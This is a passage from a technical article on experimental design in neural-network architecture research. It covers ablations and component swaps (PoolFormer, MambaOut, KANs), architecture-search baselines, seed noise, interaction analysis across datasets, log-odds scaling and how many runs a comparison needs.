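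The adaptive search usually did better than the fractional designs when noise was less than a quarter the size of the factor effects, or when interactions were more than a quarter that size. Where interactions dominated and there was no noise, it achieved 80% of the possible improvement on average, against 39% for the fractional designs. Where interactions were mild and noise was as large as the effects, the fractional designs achieved 75% and the adaptive search 69%. The adaptive search benefits from interactions because it tests each change on the best combination so far, so it tends to keep changes that work well with those already made. It doesn't measure the interactions, and it can miss the best combination.

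Training on ImageNet meets the noise condition fairly well. Daniel's rule, applied to single runs with a standard deviation of 0.094 pp, requires effects of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 pp, and eight of the thirteen steps to ConvNeXt-T are larger than that. The number of factors is less reassuring, because none of the experiments Frey and colleagues used had more than six.

Liu and colleagues also did not follow the adaptive rule strictly. Under that rule, they would have rejected depthwise convolution, which lowered accuracy by 1.23 pp, and later the relocation of the depthwise layer. They kept both because similar combinations had worked in ResNeXt and in transformers, so they expected the next step to make up for the loss. In the grid of dropout and weight decay, a strict search would have rejected each change in turn and stopped at 82.4%, although another setting in the grid reached 82.7%. A sequential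 search therefore works better with some knowledge of which changes work well together.

The path to ConvNeXt-T succeeded as a search. Liu and colleagues point out that none of the network's ingredients was new and that earlier researchers had studied them separately. How much each ingredient contributed to the 5.84 pp gain hardly matters to someone who just wants an accurate network without attention, but it matters to someone who wants to transfer a single ingredient, such as the 7×7 filters, to another network. That person needs to train some combinations that are not on the path, though not necessarily all 8,192. If interactions are small, a balanced fraction of the combinations is enough to estimate the main effects, with about as many runs as the path required.

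## Removing or replacing the component that gets the credit

Researchers often credit a network's success to one component, such as attention in a vision transformer. To test such a claim, they can replace that component with something simpler, keep the rest of the network and the training recipe the same, and retrain from random weights. If accuracy barely falls, the network didn't need the component, whereas a large drop means the component does something that its substitute can't, at least in that network.

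The substitute needs to be chosen carefully, because deleting a component usually also removes parameters and operations, and a network may do worse just because it is smaller.

Three studies from 2021 to 2024 each tested a widely praised component in roughly this way. Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang worked on all three, so the studies don't come from independent groups.

### Average pooling instead of attention

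A transformer block has two halves. A token mixer moves information between positions in the image, and a small network called a channel MLP then processes each position separately. Each half also has a normalisation layer and a residual connection, which adds the half's input to its output. In most transformers the token mixer is attention. In *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021) used the name MetaFormer for this general structure with any token mixer. They argued that the structure contributes more to accuracy than attention does.

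"MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision" replaced attention with average pooling as the token mixer. Each position receives the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood minus its own value, which the residual connection already supplies. Pooling has no learned parameters and weights all neighbours equally. Even so, the resulting network, PoolFormer-S24, reached 80.3% accuracy on ImageNet, against 79.8% for the attention-based DeiT-S, with about as many parameters and 26% fewer operations.

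That comparison isn't controlled. PoolFormer works in four stages of decreasing resolution, while DeiT-S keeps one resolution throughout. PoolFormer also has a modified normalisation layer, which adds 0.7 pp in a smaller version of the network. The comparison also uses DeiT-S's original score of 79.8%, although DeiT-S reaches 80.4% with T2.

The cleaner evidence comes from PoolFormer-S12, where Yu and colleagues changed only the token mixer:

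| Token mixer | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 1.8 | 74.3% |
| Fixed random matrix | 11.9, plus 21 frozen | 3.3 | 75.8% |
| Average pooling | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.2% |
| Depthwise convolution | 11.9 | 1.8 | 78.1% |
| Pooling, then attention in the last two stages | 16.5 | 2.5 | 81.0% |

The network reaches 74.3% without any token mixer, partly because the layers that reduce the resolution still combine neighbouring positions. A very simple mixer is therefore enough for respectable accuracy. But the choice of mixer matters, since attention in the last two stages adds 3.8 percentage points. That version is also 39% larger, but size can't fully explain the gain. It beats PoolFormer-S24, which is even larger and uses only pooling.

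A follow-up, *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022), compares networks of nearly equal size. ConvFormer-S18, which mixes tokens by convolution, reaches 83.0% accuracy, and CAFormer-S18, which combines convolution with attention, reaches 83.6%. This 0.6-point gain is much smaller than the gain from attention over pooling.

Yu and colleagues also removed other parts of PoolFormer-S12. Accuracy fell to 0.1% without residual connections, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, and to 5.7% without the channel MLP. The network clearly needs both parts, but these losses can't be treated as shares of the credit, because they add up to 149 percentage points, almost twice the accuracy of the whole network. If training fails without a component, removing it will make that component appear responsible for nearly all of the accuracy.

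### Vision Mamba without its state-space layer

Mamba is a type of network for long sequences, such as text. Its central component, the state-space layer, reads the tokens in order and keeps a summary of fixed size:

$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token, $h_t$ the summary and $y_t$ the output. Mamba computes the coefficients from the input, so it can select what to keep in the summary. The layer's computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas attention's grows with the square of the length.

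Several groups built image classifiers from Mamba blocks. Yu and Wang (2024) predicted in *MambaOut* that the blocks' state-space layer would be unnecessary for classification. A classifier has access to the whole picture at once, so processing it in order only restricts the model. The sequences are also short. A transformer block with *L* tokens and *D* channels performs $24D^2L + 4DL^2$ operations, and the term quadratic in *L* is larger only if *L* exceeds 6*D*. For a small transformer with 384 channels, that threshold is 2,304 tokens, while an ImageNet picture gives 196. The larger pictures in object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel) give about 4,000, so Yu and Wang thought the layer might help there.

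MambaOut uses a Mamba-style block that keeps a convolution but has no state-space layer, and its training recipe is based on that of DeiT. The next table compares it with three published Mamba networks of similar size and with ConvNeXt-S. Detection scores are average precision for bounding boxes on the COCO dataset, and segmentation scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20K.

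| Network | State-space layer | ImageNet accuracy | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaOut-Small | No | 84.1% | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| VMamba-S | Yes | 83.5% | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| LocalVMamba-S | Yes | 83.7% | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| VMambaV9-S | Yes | 83.6% | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | No | 83.1% | 45.4 | 48.7 |

MambaOut-Small is the most accurate classifier of the five. It trails the Mamba networks by 0.8 to 1.3 points in detection. In segmentation it ties with VMamba-S and trails the other two.

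Yu and Wang did not train a version of MambaOut with the state-space layer put back, and the published Mamba networks differ from it in other ways. According to *Norm or Direction?* (2026), VMamba uses a transformer-style block, with a state-space layer followed by a feed-forward network, while MambaOut uses a gated block, in which one branch scales the output of another, with a 7×7 depthwise convolution. The supplement to the conference version of *MambaOut* (2025) reports that enlarging this convolution from 3×3 to 7×7 improved performance.

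These differences hardly weaken the conclusion about classification. As with ConvNeXt and attention, one accurate network without the layer is enough to show that it isn't necessary. The conclusion about detection needs more evidence, because it attributes a lead to the layer that any of the other differences could have caused. ConvNeXt-S also has no state-space layer, yet it scores 2.0 points below MambaOut-Small in detection, so differences unrelated to the layer can change the score by more than the lead in question.

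### Moving a component into another network

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. An MLP multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results, and passes the sums through a fixed activation function, such as ReLU. A KAN instead learns a separate curve for every connection. Each curve is a spline, made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly.

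Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, objected that earlier comparisons had matched neither parameters nor operations. By their formulas, a KAN layer has *G* + *K* + 3 parameters per connection, where *G* is the number of spline intervals and *K* is the degree of the polynomials. With *G* = 5 and *K* = 3, that is 11 parameters and about 262 operations per connection, compared with one parameter and two operations for an MLP layer. An MLP with the same number of parameters as a KAN can therefore have far more connections, and one with the same number of operations can have even more.

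Yu and colleagues trained MLPs and KANs in many sizes and compared the best results at each size. The MLPs did better on all eight image datasets, six of eight general machine-learning datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text datasets. The KANs did better at fitting seven of eight mathematical formulas when both networks had the same number of parameters. When both used the same number of operations, the KANs did better on only two formulas and worse on one.

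Normalisation still varied, because the MLPs had normalisation layers in some tasks and the KANs never did. Yu and colleagues also recorded the best accuracy on the test set during training, which favours whichever network gets more attempts. For images, the settings they list allow 96 combinations for KANs and 24 for MLPs, so this bias probably helped the KANs, but they were still less accurate than the MLPs.

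To find out why KANs were better at formulas, Yu and colleagues gave an MLP learned spline activations like those in a KAN. This MLP matched or beat the KAN on all eight formulas. It also caught up on two machine-learning datasets where it had been behind, but improved little on images. Whether the spline came before or after the weights made no clear difference. This is good evidence that the spline explains the KANs' advantage, because adding it to a different network reproduced the effect.

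The later evidence is mixed. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reused the comparison but selected models on validation data. The MLP reached 56.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the KAN 43.32%, with a million parameters each. But *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found the KAN more accurate on nine of twelve structured datasets.

Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) used a KAN and an MLP to find low-energy states in a physics problem. The KAN beat an MLP with default settings by 0.0009 units of energy. The gap shrank to less than 0.0001 when the MLP had GELU activations and a tuned learning rate, and which network won then depended on whether training was limited by epochs or by seconds.

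Tuning each network separately can make their sizes unequal again. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly more accurate than the best KAN but had many more parameters. The paper calls that comparison unfair and adds a second one with smaller MLPs.

### Retraining without a component, or disabling it

All the swaps so far involved retraining. Disabling a component in an already trained network takes much less compute, and papers call both procedures ablation, but they measure different things. A network trained without a component can learn another way to do the task, so retraining shows whether the component is necessary. Disabling a component after training shows how much that particular network relies on it, because the network can't adapt to the change.

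In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues trace the term "ablation" to Allen Newell, who proposed in the 1970s to study speech-understanding systems by removing their parts. They disabled parts of DETR, a transformer for object detection, by setting randomly chosen weights to zero. The original DETR paper had reported that training without any encoder blocks, which process the image before the decoder locates objects, lowered average precision by only 3.9 points. Based on that paper's ablations, Hütten and colleagues expected the encoder to matter least. But when they zeroed half of the encoder's attention weights in the trained network, the overlap between predicted and true boxes fell by 39 percentage points, more than for any other part. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the order of importance changed.

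Hütten and colleagues tested both removing and replacing the content queries in another detector, DINO. These queries are learned inputs to the decoder that stay the same for every picture.

| Test | Change in box overlap | Change in classification score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the queries in the published model | +0.03 pp | +1.15 pp |
| Disabling them in a model that the researchers trained | −0.02 pp | +2.19 pp |
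| Retraining without them | −0.55 pp | +1.45 pp |

The trained detector doesn't need these queries. Hütten and colleagues suspect that the queries help early in training and then go unused, which would explain why only retraining reduced the overlap. Only one model was retrained, so the 0.55 pp difference could also be seed noise.

### Disturbances of equal size

Disabling a component removes what it computed, but it also disturbs the signal passing through the network, and that disturbance could do damage regardless of what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated the two effects in a network that combines Mamba and attention.

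They replaced the output *x* of one Mamba or attention layer with its average $\bar{x}$ over 256 images, which adds a disturbance $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the signal. They then tested the same disturbance with its channels shuffled, so that it had the same size and entered at the same place but no longer corresponded to what the layer computed. They define the content effect as the accuracy with the shuffled disturbance minus the accuracy with the real one. A positive content effect means that losing the layer's actual output lowers accuracy more than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size.

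They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and ten shuffles per layer, and ran the same test on two transformers without Mamba layers.

| Network | Mean loss from disabling one layer | Mean content effect (95% interval) | Largest content effect, in either direction | Layers with a significant content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 pp | −0.02 pp (−0.05 to 0.02) | 0.19 pp | 1 of 12 |
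| Swin-T | 1.66 pp | 0.07 pp (0.01 to 0.13) | 1.25 pp | 8 of 12 |
| DeiT-S | 2.10 pp | −0.11 pp (−0.16 to −0.05) | 8.75 pp | 7 of 12 |

In MambaVision-T, shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as real ones. Disabling one attention layer lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than disabling any other, so an ordinary ablation would have ranked it as the most important. Shuffled versions of that disturbance lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. The network is evidently sensitive to any disturbance at that point, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the layer computes.

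Results from the other two networks show that the test can detect content, although positive and negative effects partly cancel in each network's mean. In the first layer of DeiT-S, for example, shuffling raised the loss from 1.4 to 10.1 pp. MambaVision-T has less room for large content effects because disabling any one of its layers does little damage. Relative to that damage, its content effects (0.20) are about as large as those of Swin-T (0.24) and much smaller than those of DeiT-S (0.91).

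Kousar and Zia then disabled whole groups of layers. MambaVision-T lost 3.9 percentage points without its six Mamba layers, 3.7 times the sum of the losses from disabling each one alone. It lost 20.6 points without its six attention layers, seven times the corresponding sum. Shuffled disturbances in the same layers caused losses of only 1.8 and 7.8 points, even when they were aligned with each other as the real ones are. What the layers compute matters, but they can compensate for one another, so removing one at a time misses most of their combined effect.

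Within each stage, the attention layers always come after the Mamba layers, so layer type and depth are confounded. The larger loss for attention therefore doesn't prove that attention matters more than Mamba.

Kousar and Zia also fixed the coefficients of all the Mamba layers so they no longer depended on the image. This lowered accuracy by 0.79 pp, a fifth of what the Mamba layers contribute. In two larger versions, the loss was about 30% of their contribution. Most of the contribution therefore doesn't depend on Mamba's ability to select what to remember, which fits the success of MambaOut's plain convolutions in classification.

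### Components that work only in combination

Even a perfectly controlled swap measures a component in only one network. The paper by Zhang and colleagues includes an experiment that shows why this matters. The "ANOVA" in its title refers to a network structure, not to the statistical analysis. The structure approximates a function of many inputs by a sum of terms with one or two inputs each:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i r_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in S} r_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

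The set *S* contains only some of the possible pairs, so the connections are sparse. Each *r* is a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another, with learned coefficients. Zhang and colleagues crossed the two ideas on CIFAR-10, with about a million parameters in every network:

| | ReLU activation | Rational activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense connections | 56.0% | 56.8% |
| Sparse connections | 55.2% | 58.3% |

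Sparse connections lower accuracy by 0.8 pp with ReLU and raise it by 1.5 pp with rational activations, an interaction of 1.15 pp. A researcher who tested sparse connections only with ReLU would have rejected them. Removing sparse connections alone from the finished network lowers accuracy by 1.5 pp, and removing rational activations alone lowers it by 3.1 pp. These losses add up to twice the 2.3 pp that the finished network gains over the baseline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rational activations make up for the capacity lost through sparse connections.

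The reversal is uncertain because the paper doesn't report how much these four results vary across random seeds, and elsewhere it lists the full network at 59.05% for the same number of parameters, 0.75 percentage points higher than in the grid. On TabArena, a benchmark of tabular data, sparse connections helped with both activations, but again more with the rational one.

PoolFormer may depend on a combination of this kind too. Pooling over a 3×3 neighbourhood reaches only adjacent positions, but as the resolution falls from stage to stage, each position covers more of the image. In a network with a single resolution, like DeiT-S, pooling would spread information much more slowly and might be a poor substitute for attention. The swaps in PoolFormer-S12 don't show whether this is true, because they all kept the four stages.

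## Architecture, protocol, dataset and seed: two large experiments on small images

Researchers picked the networks for all these swaps by hand, so the results may not hold for other networks. Researchers who work on automated architecture search instead drew many architectures at random from a defined set and trained them all, to test how well their search algorithms worked.

In neural architecture search, a program designs the network. The researcher defines a search space, which is the set of allowed architectures, and an algorithm searches it for a good one. In the widely used DARTS space, each architecture is a small graph called a cell. Every connection in the cell is one of eight operations, such as a type of convolution or pooling, and the full network is a stack of cells. After the search, researchers train the chosen architecture from scratch and report its accuracy. That accuracy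 depends on the search space, the algorithm and the final training recipe, but researchers have often credited it to the algorithm.

### Eight search algorithms against random choice

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, compared eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they drew eight architectures at random from its search space and found eight more by running the search eight times. They trained both groups with the method's own recipe. Since the groups shared a search space and a recipe, the difference between their average accuracies measures the search algorithm's effect on accuracy.

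Searching for an architecture added little over choosing one at random. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones, and only one method, PDARTS, beat random choice on all five datasets.

The random architectures from different methods' search spaces differed from one another by much more than this, which led Yang and colleagues to suspect the training recipes. They trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with ten recipes. The simplest was 600 epochs without extras. The most elaborate had 1,500 epochs, automatically selected augmentations, Cutout (which blanks out a square of each training picture) and several other additions. Accuracy differed by more than 3 pp between these two recipes. With the elaborate one, the best of the eight architectures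 reached 98.15%, only 0.25 pp below the best published result at the time.

This is strong evidence that a high CIFAR-10 score was a poor measure of the search algorithm behind it. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the recipe is often far more important than the architecture, which is harder to establish. Their most elaborate recipe increases the number of channels, which changes the architecture. The comparison also depends on the levels tested, as the shares of variance did in the ResNet-50 grid. The recipes ranged from bare to elaborate, while the architectures came from a space that experts had already narrowed to good designs.

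To see how narrow that space is, Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from it with one recipe. Mean accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 pp and a range of 96.18% to 97.56%. They then replaced the eight operations with a deliberately poor set that included plain 11×11 convolutions. Mean accuracy fell by only 0.18 pp, so how the cells are built and stacked probably matters more than the operations inside them.

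### What a second seed does to a ranking

Yang and colleagues also trained 32 random architectures with two seeds each. Switching seeds changed an architecture's accuracy by 0.13 pp on average and by 0.39 pp at most. About 26% of the pairs of architectures swapped places between the two rankings. This corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.48, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

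These results make it possible to estimate how much of the spread among the 214 architectures is seed noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two runs of one architecture differ on average by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13σ. An average difference of 0.13 pp gives a σ of about 0.12 pp. Variances of independent sources add up, so

$$\sigma_{\text{architecture}}^2 \approx 0.23^2 - 0.12^2 \approx 0.20^2.$$

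The true accuracies of the architectures have a standard deviation of about 0.20 pp, and seed noise makes up roughly a quarter of the variance in single runs. Averaging four seeds per architecture would cut that share to less than a tenth.

The same estimate also casts doubt on their finding that architecture rankings change with depth. Many search methods look for cells in a shallow network and then build a deeper one from them. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures with 8 cells and again with 20. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.54, and some architectures moved by up to 18 places. But changing only the seed had reordered architectures at least as much. Although they used the same seed at both depths, networks of different depths don't start from the same weights, so seed noise could account for all of the reordering.

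### How later search papers separate recipe from architecture

Search papers since then have dealt with the recipe in several ways. Týbl and Neumann (2025), in *Universal Neural Architecture Space*, fix one recipe for every network. Five networks of similar size, each trained for 150 epochs on ImageNet, reached these accuracies:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Accuracy |
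|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.8 | 9.0 | 75.19% |
| EfficientNet | 24.0 | 6.0 | 80.52% |
| CoAtNet (convolution and attention) | 26.9 | 8.4 | 80.58% |
| Vision transformer | 26.4 | 18.4 | 80.64% |
| UniNAS-A (found by search) | 26.8 | 9.0 | 81.15% |

(Týbl and Neumann count multiplications and additions separately, so these numbers of operations are about twice as large as those given for ResNet-50 earlier.)

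Much of the ResNet's deficit in the table may come from a shared training recipe that doesn't suit it. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, reached 79.9% with the longer A2 recipe.

In *confopt*, Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025) tested seven search methods on nine variants of the DARTS space. They trained each of the 63 resulting architectures under nine recipes, a grid of three learning rates and three weight decays. The ranking of the methods depended on whether the comparison used the default recipe, another fixed recipe or the best of the nine. In a deep, narrow variant of the space, the method FairDARTS ranked first by its best accuracy (90.85%) but fifth by its average (83.73%). However, all 63 architectures did best at the same learning rate, 0.1, so tuning the shared recipe once, on a few architectures, might have removed much of the disagreement. The rankings also differed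 between variants of the space, and for some pairs they were moderately reversed.

In Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, a language model proposes both architectures and recipes, so the two are confounded in the final result. To separate them, Jeong and colleagues first kept the model's initial architecture and let it tune only the recipe for 160 trials. On CIFARTile, a task made from groups of four CIFAR-10 pictures, this lowered the error rate from 69.64% to 57.23%. Searching over both for 160 trials lowered it to 11.20%. They also retrained their final architecture with the recipe of einspace, an earlier search method. That gives three cells of a two-by-two grid of error rates:

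| | einspace's recipe | AgentNAS's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| einspace's architecture | 37.24% | not tested |
| AgentNAS's architecture | 17.99% | 8.48% |

Under einspace's recipe, the new architecture's error rate is 19.25 pp lower than the old one's. Switching the new architecture to the new recipe lowers the error rate by another 9.51 pp. Both differences are large compared with the standard deviation of 3.35 pp that Jeong and colleagues found when they repeated the whole procedure with ten seeds. Without the fourth cell, however, we don't know how much the new recipe would have helped the old architecture, so the main effects and the interaction remain unknown.

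The relative contributions of recipe and architecture also vary with the type of data. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, attributes 81% of a search's improvement on English text to architecture. But on molecules written as strings of characters, an agent that could change only the recipe did better than one that could change both.

### Three networks on three datasets, fifty times each

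Few experiments repeat every cell often enough to measure seed noise in each one. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three networks on three datasets, with 50 runs per cell and 450 in total. The networks were ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50; ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer; and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which Liu and colleagues derived from ResNet-50. One of the datasets, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Huang decided in advance to report test accuracy after the last epoch, so that choosing the best epoch could not inflate the results.

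| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.68% (0.14) | 77.04% (0.24) | 65.42% (0.27) |
| ViT-Tiny | 93.68% (0.23) | 70.06% (0.46) | 55.55% (0.44) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 96.61% (0.13) | 79.34% (0.33) | 67.82% (0.69) |
| Lead of ResNet-18 over ViT-Tiny | +1.00 pp | +6.98 pp | +9.88 pp |
| Lead of ResNet-18 over ConvNeXt-Tiny | −1.93 pp | −2.30 pp | −2.39 pp |

(The standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points, is in brackets. Huang calculated the leads before rounding.)

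ResNet-18's lead over ViT-Tiny is almost ten times as large on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but it trails ConvNeXt-Tiny by nearly the same amount on both. Huang's paper is about the precision of comparisons and doesn't include an analysis of variance, but its cell means are enough to calculate one.

With three levels per factor, one number no longer describes the interaction. Each cell has its own interaction term, which is the part of its accuracy that the network's average and the dataset's average don't explain:

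$$I_{ij} = \bar{y}_{ij} - \bar{y}_{i\cdot} - \bar{y}_{\cdot j} + \bar{y}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Here $\bar{y}_{ij}$ is the mean of the cell for network *i* and dataset *j*, $\bar{y}_{i\cdot}$ the network's mean over the three datasets, $\bar{y}_{\cdot j}$ the dataset's mean over the three networks, and $\bar{y}_{\cdot\cdot}$ the overall mean. For ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, this is 93.68 − 73.10 − 94.99 + 77.80 = +3.39 pp. The full set is:

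| Interaction term (pp) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −1.56 | +0.31 | +1.24 |
| ViT-Tiny | +3.39 | −0.72 | −2.68 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −1.84 | +0.40 | +1.43 |

The two convolutional networks have nearly the same pattern, and ViT-Tiny has the opposite one. The difference between ViT-Tiny and the average of the other two accounts for 99.8% of the interaction's sum of squares. One plausible reason is that transformers need more examples, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class while the other two datasets have only 500. But the datasets also differ in number of classes and, for Tiny ImageNet, in image size, so this experiment can't confirm that explanation.

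The dataset accounts for 92.0% of the total variation, the network for 6.3%, the interaction for 1.7% and seed noise for less than 0.1%. The dataset's share reflects only that some datasets are harder than others, so it's more useful to compare the interaction with the network effect. The interaction's sum of squares is 27% of the network's. Its *F* is about 2,700, which is too large to be due to chance, even though the cells' unequal noise violates an assumption of the test.

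Even the small change in ConvNeXt-Tiny's lead over ResNet-18 is real. The lead grows by 0.46 pp from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, with a standard error of 0.11 pp.

### Crossing with datasets doesn't separate architecture from recipe

The design is a full factorial, but its factors are the dataset and a package of architecture and recipe. Huang trained ResNet-18 with the SGD optimiser for 100 to 200 epochs. The other two networks had the AdamW optimiser, 300 epochs and stronger augmentation. Write $A_i$ for the effect of the architecture, $R_i$ for that of its recipe and $D_j$ for that of the dataset. Then the mean of each cell is

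$$\bar{y}_{ij} = m + (A_i + R_i) + D_j + (AD_{ij} + RD_{ij}) + \text{noise}.$$

For simplicity, $R_i$ includes any interaction between an architecture and its recipe. The terms in brackets always occur together, so adding datasets or seeds cannot separate them. ResNet-18's growing lead over ViT-Tiny could mean that convolution has a larger advantage on harder datasets, that ResNet-18's recipe does, or both. Huang acknowledges this and treats the differences as evidence about configurations.

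ViT-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny have much more similar recipes. The main difference Huang mentions is that ViT-Tiny's training limits the size of the gradients. ConvNeXt-Tiny still leads by 2.93, 9.28 and 12.27 pp on the three datasets, so the interaction probably doesn't come only from the recipes. However, ConvNeXt-Tiny has about 28 million parameters, while ViT-Tiny, with 12 layers and 192 channels, has about 5 million. Training ResNet-18 with the AdamW recipe as well would add only three cells and show how much the older recipe affects its results.

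### Percentage points or log-odds

All three networks have accuracies close to 100% on CIFAR-10. ViT-Tiny misclassifies only 6.32% of the images, so no network can beat it by 9.88 percentage points on this dataset. Some of the interaction must therefore come from the fact that accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

A common remedy is to convert each accuracy *p*, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

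Log-odds have no upper limit. At accuracy *p*, a small difference in log-odds corresponds to a difference in accuracy about *p*(1 − *p*) times as large. That factor is roughly 0.05 at an accuracy of 95% and 0.24 at 60%, so the same difference in log-odds corresponds to more than four times as many percentage points at 60% as at 95%.

| Lead | Unit | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
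| ResNet-18 over ViT-Tiny | pp | 1.00 | 6.98 | 9.88 |
| | log-odds | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny over ResNet-18 | pp | 1.93 | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| | log-odds | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny over ViT-Tiny | pp | 2.93 | 9.28 | 12.27 |
| | log-odds | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

ResNet-18's lead over ViT-Tiny is about 10 times as large on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, but only 2.3 times as large in log-odds. Its log-odds lead of 0.41 on Tiny ImageNet would amount to 2.05 pp on CIFAR-10. The ceiling therefore explains most of the drop from 9.88 pp on Tiny ImageNet to 1.00 pp on CIFAR-10, but not the part from 2.05 pp to 1.00 pp.

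The conversion has the opposite effect on ConvNeXt-Tiny's lead over ResNet-18. The lead was nearly constant in percentage points, but in log-odds it is more than four times as large on CIFAR-10 as on Tiny ImageNet. ConvNeXt-Tiny makes 36% fewer errors than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but only 7% fewer on Tiny ImageNet.

Overall, the interaction is weaker in log-odds. Its sum of squares falls from 27% to 9% of that for the network, which is still far more than seed noise can explain. Some other scale would remove the interaction completely. The three networks rank the same on every dataset, and the accuracy ranges of the three datasets don't overlap, so one could stretch each range separately until the networks' leads were the same on every dataset. But the only reason to use such a scale would be to remove the interaction.

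Percentage points are the natural unit for measuring how many more images a network will classify correctly. Log-odds or relative error rates are better for judging whether an advantage carries over to a harder dataset. Papers that claim an architecture "helps more" on one dataset than another should state the scale and report the raw accuracies, so that readers can calculate the effect on another scale.

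### How many runs a comparison needs

Huang gives a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect. Solving it for the number of runs per model gives

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here δ is the true difference, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the two models' seed noise. The *z* values, from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, which means the test detects a true difference of δ in 80% of experiments.

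With a noise of 0.10 pp in both models, as in the 100-seed experiment on ResNet-50, detecting a difference of 0.10 pp takes

$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.10^2 + 0.10^2)}{0.10^2} = 15.7,$$

or 16 runs per model. A *t* test that estimates the noise from the same runs needs 17. A difference of differences involves four cells, so four variances take the place of two, and each cell needs twice as many runs:

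| True difference | Runs per model, two models | Runs per cell, difference of differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 pp | 63 | 126 |
| 0.10 pp | 16 | 32 |
| 0.20 pp | 4 | 8 |

(The smallest numbers assume that the noise is already known from other runs.)

The total rises fourfold, from 32 runs to 128, because there are also twice as many cells. If each run took the 220 GPU-hours of an A2 run, the simple comparison would take about 7,000 GPU-hours and the interaction about 28,000.

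A two-by-two grid with eight runs per cell has 16 runs at each level of each factor, so the same 32 runs can detect main effects of 0.10 pp for both factors. But they would detect an interaction (a difference of differences) of 0.10 pp only 29% of the time. A non-significant interaction in an experiment of this size is therefore weak evidence that there is no interaction.

The noise also varies from cell to cell, so an estimate from one dataset can be badly wrong for another. To detect a difference of 0.10 pp between ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, Huang would need 29 runs of each on CIFAR-10 but 431 on Tiny ImageNet, where ConvNeXt-Tiny's standard deviation is 0.69 pp.

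Huang tried to reduce the number of runs needed by adjusting each run's final accuracy for its validation loss a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per model, this narrowed the confidence intervals for eight of the nine comparisons by 1.9% to 8.8%. Even an 8.8% narrowing saves only about 17% of the runs. With ten runs per model, the adjustment widened all nine intervals, because ten runs are too few to estimate it well.

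### Datasets as a sample

Fifty runs per cell make the estimates for these three datasets very precise. Averaged over the datasets, ResNet-18 leads ViT-Tiny by 5.95 pp, with a 95% interval of about ±0.07 pp. That interval is far too narrow if applied to other datasets, which readers usually want to know about too.

In statistics, a factor is fixed if the experimenter cares only about the levels tested, as with Huang's three networks. It is random if the levels are a sample from a larger population that the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about. Seeds are always random, because the particular seeds used are of no interest in themselves. Architectures can be fixed or random. Yang and colleagues drew theirs at random from the DARTS space, so their standard deviation of 0.23 pp describes that whole space under one recipe.

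If the datasets are random, the lead of one network over another varies from dataset to dataset, and this variation becomes part of the error. With *d* datasets and *n* runs per cell, the variance of the average lead is

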